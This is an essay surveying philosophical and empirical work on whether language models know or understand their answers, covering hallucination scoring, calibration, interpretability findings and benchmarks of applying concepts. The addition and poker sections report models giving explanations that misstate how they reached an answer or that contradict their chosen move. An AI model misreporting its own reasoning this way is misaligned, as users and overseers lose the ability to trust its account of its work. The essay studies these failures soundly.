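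People can also lack a model of what they are talking about. A child can say that faulty wiring caused a fire without having a working model of cables and heat, but most philosophers would say without qualification that the child knows what caused it. If so, lacking a model of the world doesn't by itself prevent a chatbot from knowing the cause in the ordinary sense.

### Generating text and judging

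Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think even this concedes too much. They describe a language model as walking on an enormous graph, where each point is a word or piece of a word and each line between points carries a probability learned from text. To answer a question, the model moves from point to point, choosing each step partly at random. Nothing in the process checks whether the sentence is true, so true and false sentences come about in the same way. A larger model only makes better estimates of what is likely to come next. People, by contrast, perceive a situation, weigh reasons and monitor themselves for error before they judge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it "epistemia" when plausible wording replaces this process and readers feel they know something that nobody has evaluated.

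Their warning about readers is sensible regardless of what chatbots know. Their argument about the machines is weaker. People also produce sentences one word at a time, which doesn't show whether they judged the matter first. Researchers can test the claim that nothing inside a model separates truth from falsehood, and the probes that found internal marks of truth count against it.

On their account, a model's answer is true only when the probabilities *happen* to match the facts. For well-known facts, the match is no accident. People write that Paris is the capital of France because it is. If the government had moved to Lyon a century ago, the training text and the model's answer would reflect that. A thermometer is informative for a similar reason, since its reading would have differed if the temperature had. For facts that hardly anyone has written down, no such link exists, and the description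 of a model drifting towards likely words is much more accurate.

### Five definitions and a platypus

Whether language models know anything depends partly on what knowledge is. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, apply the traditional definition and conclude that language models do not meet it because they lack belief, justification and any way of evaluating truth. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compare five definitions from philosophy, all of which require the claim to be true, and work out what each would mean for a language model.

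| Kind of definition | What else it takes | What to look for in a chatbot that blames the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | A belief that fits with the model's other beliefs | Does it also accept what follows, such as that the cause was electrical? |
| Justified true belief | A belief with a justification | Can someone trace the answer to good grounds, such as the published report? |
| Knowledge as basic | A state of knowing that isn't built up from belief and other parts | Does it store what it knows differently from what it merely finds likely? |
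| Intellectual virtue | A belief that comes from good habits of mind, such as caring about truth | Did it reach the answer through the evidence, or through a shortcut that happened to work? |
| Prediction | A belief that helps to make correct predictions | Does it expect the cable to show signs of overheating? |

The first definition requires far more than a correct reply. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, Llama-3 knows that platypuses are mammals only if it accepts that claim, accepts what follows from it and rejects what conflicts with it. A model that called the platypus a mammal but denied that platypuses have backbones would have produced a true sentence without knowing, by this standard, that platypuses are mammals. No test can cover everything that follows from a claim, so a researcher has to check a sample.

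Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 philosophers and computer scientists. Only 11 per cent of the philosophers said that language models know things, compared with 34 per cent of the computer scientists. The survey dates from 2024, before most of the evidence about belief in the last section, and respondents may have disagreed about what "know" means rather than about the models. Still, Cappelen and Dever's starting point, which they regard as plain observation, was a minority view in both groups.

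### Answering only if you know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, Nachum and two other colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew, an instruction something like the knowledge norm. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The model guessed, like the lucky guesser in the fire case, but all three of its dates were wrong. Even if one had been right, we would not say that the model knew it.

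Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. They compare writing only true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. The sorting test contains equal numbers of each, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. Leaving out some small corrections, they prove that

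share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

Spelling follows patterns, so a model sorts correct from incorrect spellings almost perfectly and rarely misspells anything. If a model has never come across someone's birthday, it has no pattern to use and can only guess whether each date is correct, so it sorts half of the dates wrongly. The formula then implies that nearly every date it writes for that person will be wrong, as one would expect when 364 of the 365 possible dates are false.

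The same reasoning gives an estimate of how often this will happen. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Using a method from Alan Turing, we can estimate that about 20 per cent of further birthday statements would concern people who aren't in the text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that has just finished this stage should then get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true. By contrast, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which appear many times in the text.

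The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match those of the text it learned from. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would imitate human writing very poorly. So the result doesn't show that chatbots must hallucinate. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions are unanswerable, but a model can always decline to answer.

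### Why models guess

The training that chatbots receive after the first stage could teach them to decline to answer. DeVilling argued that they don't learn this because human raters like confident replies. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

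Their remedy is to take points off for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a model that assigns its answer a 60 per cent probability of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it does better to abstain and score 0. Under ordinary marking, which has no penalty, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6. In general, answering is better than abstaining only if *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty.

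| Points lost for an error | Answering pays if the model is surer than | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

To do well under every penalty, a model needs to be well calibrated and to act on its confidence. This resembles Dorst and Mandelkern's account of guessing, except that here the model can avoid the risk of error by not answering, rather than by giving a vaguer answer.

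A model that did this perfectly would still not be following the knowledge norm. Unless the penalty for an error exceeded 999,999 points, it would say flatly that your ticket in a million-ticket lottery had lost. Yet nobody knows from the odds alone that a ticket lost. Calibration measures how well a model estimates its chance of being right, which is useful to anyone who relies on the model, but it can't distinguish knowledge from a very high chance of being right.

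### Four models and 4,326 questions

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the scheme on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that are simple to state but often obscure, such as which years Santa Anna was vice-president of Mexico. Each question came with its scoring rule.

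All four models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, so they had some ability to tell which answers were doubtful. But they didn't decline often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though the rule it had just been given made answering worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence.

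The researchers also tried a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then compared the two answers. If they agreed, it gave the first, and otherwise it said that it didn't know. This reduced errors in all four models. Under ordinary marking it also lowered their scores, because some of the answers it withheld would have been right. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty there is no reason to decline, so in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers.)

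The safeguard works because invented details tend to vary between attempts, as Kalai's birthday did. So a model can often detect that it has invented an answer by answering the question again, even when its first answer showed no sign of doubt. But a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it, and the method won't catch it.

Accuracy scores can also hide how often a model gives wrong answers instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. When the instructions made clear that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini guessed too and became the more accurate of the two.

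Obscure facts are a hard test, so these results don't show that the models are unreliable about everything. They do suggest that it is a mistake to ask whether a model knows things in general. A model that names the capital of Spain would almost never get that wrong. But when it correctly dates Santa Anna's vice-presidency, it resembles Henry, who looks at the one real barn in a county full of fakes. The answer may even come from reliable training text, but if the model would have answered a dozen related questions just as firmly and got many wrong, it seems generous to say that it knew.

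### Familiar names

Kalai and colleagues mention earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is accurate. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal activity that leads the model to decline a question is on by default, and activity that marks a name as familiar switches it off. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers artificially switched on the activity that marks a name as familiar, the model invented an answer about Batkin.

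So the model's "I don't know" depends on an internal signal that responds to what the model has and hasn't encountered before, and isn't just a polite phrase learned from its examples. But the signal responds to the name of the person asked about. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. It had evidently encountered his name often enough to stop it from declining, but it didn't have the fact it needed. People make the same mistake when they confidently credit Churchill with a quotation that isn't his.

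For knowledge, the signal would have to respond to whether the model has the particular fact. The more closely it did so, the better the model could follow an instruction to answer only if it knew.

### "How do you know?"

A person who answers a question should be ready to defend the answer, and Gerken holds that nobody should assert anything without being able to give reasons for it. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) distinguishes justification that consists in reliably passing on truths from reflective justification, which requires grasping why a claim is true. Hila thinks that language models come close to the first kind but lack the second, because the people who established the claims, rather than the models, have the grounds for them.

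If reliability is enough for justification, a chatbot can know things without being able to say how it knows them. Henry doesn't need a theory of eyesight to know that he sees a barn on an ordinary road. Many people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but couldn't say where they learned it. Being unable to give reasons matters more for answers that people normally work out.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning does seem to produce its answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. Models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. If someone asked how it knew, it could cite the spelling. In the passage they quote, it left out one of the Es.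 This didn't affect the count of Ds, but the same reasoning would have given the wrong number of Es.

In other cases, the reasons a model offers are not the ones that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. One path inside the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation would justify the answer, but it misreports how the model reached it. The mistake doesn't show that the model didn't know the sum, since the method it used is also reliable, but it is a reason to distrust the model's explanations when an answer is in doubt.

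A model can also solve a problem without writing out any reasoning, which leaves no record like R1's spelling to consult. Its answer may be just as reliable, so on the reliability account of justification it may know as much as a model that shows its work. If justification has to be reflective, it is harder to find out whether the model's answer is justified.

People who rely on a chatbot can still test a reason it gives, at least when the reason is a document. Suppose the chatbot has been given the fire investigator's report and blames the wiring, citing the damaged cable described in the report. The neighbour could start a new conversation and supply an altered copy that says the cable was intact. If the chatbot still blames the wiring and cites the report, then its first answer wasn't based on the report either, even though that answer was true.

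## Whether machines understand what they answer

A chatbot might know that faulty wiring burned the house down and still be in the same position as the child, who can name the right cause but can't say how wiring starts a fire. Some philosophers treat understanding why as a richer kind of knowledge. Applying that idea to machines raises the disputed question of whether they have beliefs, so Chen and colleagues suggest looking for representations with the right causal content, whether or not they count as beliefs.

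There are two main accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, a system understands something because of what is inside it, such as a representation of how one thing depends on another. On an ability-based account, it understands something because of what it can do, such as solve problems or predict what would happen if things were different. Someone who holds either account can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience.

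### A look-up table and an equation

Chen and colleagues compare two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One is a look-up table of observed distances. The other calculates the distance from a formula based on Newton's laws:

distance = ½ × *g* × *t*²

Here *t* is the time in seconds and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. For a fall of 2 seconds, the formula gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which makes a real object fall slightly less far. The table can therefore be more accurate for the times it includes. In the paper's example, the table is right on 83 per cent of the test inputs and the equation on 76 per cent.

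If understanding means doing well on this test, the table understands falling objects better. But people who judge understanding by ability usually expect a system to handle new cases. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, the equation gives 30.6 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives no answer. A model-based account ranks the equation higher in understanding despite its lower score on the original test, because the equation represents how distance depends on time. On this account, test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding.

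| Account | Which system ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Ability, judged by the original test | the table |
| Ability, judged by new times | the equation |
| Inner model | the equation |
| Either account, with the right history required | depends on where each system came from |
| Either account, with experience required | no clear ranking |

The requirement about history can matter even when two systems have the same internal state. Suppose a therapy chatbot has learned about a patient, Alex, from months of conversation. It would be in the same state if it had talked to a different Alex with the same problems. If it seems to understand only the Alex it has met, that must be because of its history.

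Ranking the equation above the table doesn't show that the equation understands falling objects, and few people would say that a calculator programmed with the formula does. Each of the main accounts also has a difficulty. If someone's brain encoded Newton's law but he usually misapplied it, we might hesitate to say he understood it, so an inner model presumably has to guide what the system does. Ability accounts need a way to decide how far to generalise from a test. A system that predicts falls in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized ones in a vacuum.

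### Three classic doubts

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room. People pass him messages in Chinese, and he follows a book of instructions to work out which characters to pass back. To the people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since a computer does nothing more than the man does.

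The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system. No single brain cell understands Chinese, but a Chinese speaker does, and perhaps the man and the book together do too. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply can say that this doesn't distinguish the man from the program he is running. The example also doesn't specify what is in the book. If the book only lists replies, it is like the look-up table, but it might instead contain something like the equation. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may deny that the man understands partly because he lacks the experience a Chinese speaker has. If so, the example won't persuade someone who doesn't think understanding requires experience.

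In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. It could hold an intelligent conversation just by looking up its replies, and Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

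This is a strong objection to accounts based only on a fixed set of answers, but language models don't work like Block's machine. They memorise some passages, but as Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A more careful sceptic says that models succeed only on problems similar to ones they have seen, and testing that claim requires experiments with unfamiliar problems.

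Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins replying to one person in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing. But when that person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fend it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

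Mandelkern and Linzen's point about borrowed words suggests that a model's words may refer to bears and sticks because the people who wrote its training text had encountered them. Critics say that a model would also need perception or an intention to communicate. Text can also carry more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. The Othello network, for example, learned to track a board from lists of moves. The octopus argument doesn't directly apply to models that also learn from images or act through other software.

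### Concepts, facts and principles

Searle's and Block's examples depend on how a system works, so evidence from inside real neural networks is directly relevant to them. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort this evidence into three levels of understanding, each of which consists of making connections.

At the first level, a network connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. At its strongest, the pattern responds only to that bridge. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The pattern therefore affects the model's answers.

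At the second level, the network connects concepts into facts, for instance when activity for the bridge sets off activity for San Francisco. The Othello network is also at this level, because it updates its record of the board as the game changes. At the third level, a network finds a principle behind many facts and no longer needs to store them separately. A chatbot at the second level might connect this house's fire with a damaged cable, and one at the third might also have a general method to work out when cables overheat.

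### From memorised sums to a general method

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the third level is the network, mentioned earlier, that learned a kind of addition in which the numbers start again from 0 after 112. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 113 more than 13. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network on only some of the 12,769 possible sums and gave it no rules.

At first it memorised. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right too, because it had developed a general method:

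1. It represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours.
2. It combines the two rotations. Starting from 0, 55 steps followed by 71 more go past 0 once and end at 13. The network does this by multiplying and adding coordinates, using formulas from school trigonometry such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.
3. It scores every possible answer by how close it is to the final position. The right answer gets the top score, but its neighbours, 12 and 14, score almost as highly.
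4. It does the same on other circles, where each step is a larger part of a full turn, and adds up the scores. Only the right answer scores highly on every circle.

The network used five circles. The table shows how three of them could separate 13 from two wrong answers, if the top score on each circle is 1.

| Answer | Steps of 1/113 of a turn | Steps of 10/113 | Steps of 40/113 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
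| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.61 | 1.24 |
| 30 | 0.59 | −1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The researchers also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training to test the general method and the memorised sums separately. They found that the general method had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memory. The training also penalised large internal numbers, which favours compact methods, and this penalty eventually removed the memorised sums.

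This is strong evidence that a network trained only to predict answers can switch from storing them to calculating them by a general rule. Beckmann and Queloz go further, saying that the network meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding because it unifies many facts under one principle and extends that principle to new cases. That seems too generous. The network resembles someone who can apply the leap-year rule perfectly without knowing why there are leap years. It couldn't calculate 55 + 71 if the numbers started again after 113 instead of 112, because its method is built around circles with 113 positions.

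The method also stayed fixed once training ended. Beckmann and Queloz say that language models are usually worse than people at discovering a new principle while working on a problem, as the ARC-AGI puzzles require. Each puzzle shows a few patterns before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule. According to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*, OpenAI's o3 scored only 3 per cent on the second version of the test in May 2025. Later models have scored far higher.

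### Predicting orbits with and without forces

A network can also predict new cases well without finding the principle behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted where planets would go, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. Someone who understood Newton's theory would need few examples, but the network's predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got nonsensical laws that differed from one data set to another.

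In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to the network's design. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu's team gave their network ordinary numbers and added noise to its training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent the forces, as in Newton's theory.

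On a model-based account, the second network understands the orbit better than the first, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. Testing only whether the networks could continue an orbit might not reveal this difference. But the researchers supplied part of the insight, because in Newton's theory a planet's next position depends only on its last few positions. Their result shows that networks like these can learn such principles, but not that they usually will.

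### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz warn that a language model's answer typically combines several mechanisms running in parallel, so a good one may operate alongside memorised passages and crude shortcuts. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly followed the logical form of an argument. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit, because its associations with the words overrode the logic.

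Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's success on many tasks doesn't show whether it relies on a unifying principle or on many shortcuts, and so doesn't justify the trust we would place in a person who understood the subject. People use shortcuts too, and are more willing to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is plausible. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and tend to look for a simpler principle. This contrast is fair for a model that answers immediately, but less clearly so for one that writes out its reasoning and checks it.

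Their warning does show the limits of evidence from inside a model. Finding a sound mechanism for reasoning about overheating cables wouldn't show that this mechanism produced the chatbot's answer about the house. Researchers would also have to disable it and see whether the answer changed.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Unlike the orbit network, a chatbot has been trained on many statements of Newton's law and can state it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models misjudged whether something was an example of it about 28 per cent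 of the time, and they failed about 40 per cent of the time both at producing an example and at editing one.

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that fitted it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few questions are enough to test them. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining one and when writing one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, an exam designed for people can't show that the models understand.

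Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples and then judge them in a separate query. On a scale where 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded their own answers. The average score on the same scale was 0.62. One model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it. The researchers count every such conflict as a misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. The cousin error could also be a slip, of the kind people make about their own relatives.

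*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't give the test to any people. The lack of human results is the most serious gap in the study, since its main claim is that people who define a concept correctly can also use it. The post also complains that the researchers doubled the error rates. They doubled the rates for judging examples, to allow for guessing, and the 28 per cent given above is the rate before doubling. But the post halves the rates for producing and editing examples too, which the researchers hadn't doubled, so it understates the models' errors on those tasks.

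Some of the failures may have little to do with the concept. Models receive text in chunks that don't match syllables, so a model could know exactly what a haiku is and still miscount. Millière and Buckner point out more generally that a system can fail because of some other demand in the task, just as it can succeed by a shortcut. But the mismatch with syllables can't explain errors in game theory.

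### Newer tests of applying what one knows

The models in that study came out in 2024 and early 2025. The low score of o3-mini suggests that models that reason before answering contradict themselves less. Newer studies have tried to distinguish having information from being able to use it.

*KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models in Korean on questions that needed the same knowledge at each level of difficulty but made it progressively harder to apply. Among three Korean models, lack of knowledge caused 41.8 per cent of failures at the easiest level and 14.3 per cent at the hardest, while the share caused by misapplying knowledge rose from 37.3 to 76.9 per cent. Even when the researchers supplied the necessary facts, accuracy at the hardest level ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 per cent. Telling the models how to apply those facts raised it by another 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points. A model can therefore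 have every fact it needs and still answer incorrectly, though the best one seldom did.

The gap can be far wider on questions about other people's minds. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet that has gone mouldy inside. A model may correctly answer that she doesn't know about the mould, but then predict that she will complain to the shop instead of paying. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly identified what people in stories knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time, but was right only 27.5 per cent of the time when it had to apply that information. The gap varied greatly between models and tasks. Extra help in the prompt and further training each closed part of it.

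Poker allows a more exact comparison because a model can state its numbers and its rule before it acts. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), models had to fold if their chance of winning was below a certain figure and raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above that figure. In a third of its errors, a Claude Haiku model stated plausible numbers and the right rule, then chose a move that didn't follow from them. It tended to justify cautious moves with phrases like "marginal strength". For another model, the share was 8.4 per cent. Because these are shares of errors rather than of all decisions, they don't show how often either model misapplied the rule.

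*TempoBench* (2025) comes closest to testing an understanding of causes. Leading models worked out what a system would do, step by step, with 75.3 to 96 per cent accuracy. They were worse at picking out only the conditions that had caused a particular result. Models that didn't reason first found about 94 per cent of the real causes, but roughly half of the conditions they listed had made no difference. Models that reasoned at length were more selective but found only about half of the real causes.

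On an ability-based account, these gaps count directly against understanding, but they don't necessarily show that it is absent. A student who needs a hint to solve a problem understands less than one who solves it without help, but more than one who can't solve it even with the hint. On a model-based account, the gaps are weaker evidence against understanding, since a model may represent the right connection and fail to use it. The results also vary so much that a single verdict on language models would be wrong for many of them.

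### What would settle the question

Suppose the neighbour wants to know whether a chatbot understands why her house burned down. If understanding is an ability, she should ask about cases where the familiar answer is wrong. For example, if a house had a damaged cable but its electricity had been off for a month before the fire, a chatbot that merely associates damaged cables with fires would still blame the cable. She could also ask what would have happened in her own house if a fuse had blown. No finite set of questions covers every case, but teachers have the same problem with students. If the chatbot answered correctly across many new and varied cases, without hints, someone who holds that understanding is an ability would have no good reason to deny that it understood.

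If understanding requires an inner model, then to show that a chatbot understands, researchers would have to find a representation of how the damage, the current, the heat and the timber depend on each other. Altering the part for the current should change the chatbot's answers about heat and fire but leave its other answers unchanged. Researchers would also have to show that this representation, and not a shortcut, usually produces the answers. Existing methods can do something like this for small networks and narrow tasks, but not yet for everything a large model says about fires.

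Developers would need records, rather than tests, to check whether the chatbot meets a requirement about its history. They could check whether its training text included the investigator's report, or whether it had read the report during the conversation. The records can't settle whether a connection through other people's writing is good enough, which Bender and Koller dispute, because that disagreement is about what understanding is.

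If understanding requires conscious experience, how much a test can show about a machine's understanding depends on why the experience is needed. Chen and colleagues mention a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. They suggest that people may need to experience love only in order to form the right inner model of it. If so, a machine that formed the same model another way might understand love without having felt it, and researchers could test for that understanding by looking for the model.

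But if the experience is itself part of understanding, a chatbot could pass every test described here without settling whether it understands. Asking the chatbot wouldn't help, because it has learned from human descriptions of experience and could produce similar ones whether or not it had any. Examining its network wouldn't help either, because there is no accepted theory of which internal states go with experience. We also can't observe other people's experience directly, but unlike a chatbot, they have bodies and brains like ours, which gives us a reason to think they have it.

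The requirement is more plausible for some subjects than for others. Someone may need to know what grief is like to understand what losing the house meant to its owner. It is much harder to name a feeling that anyone needs in order to understand how a damaged cable overheats.
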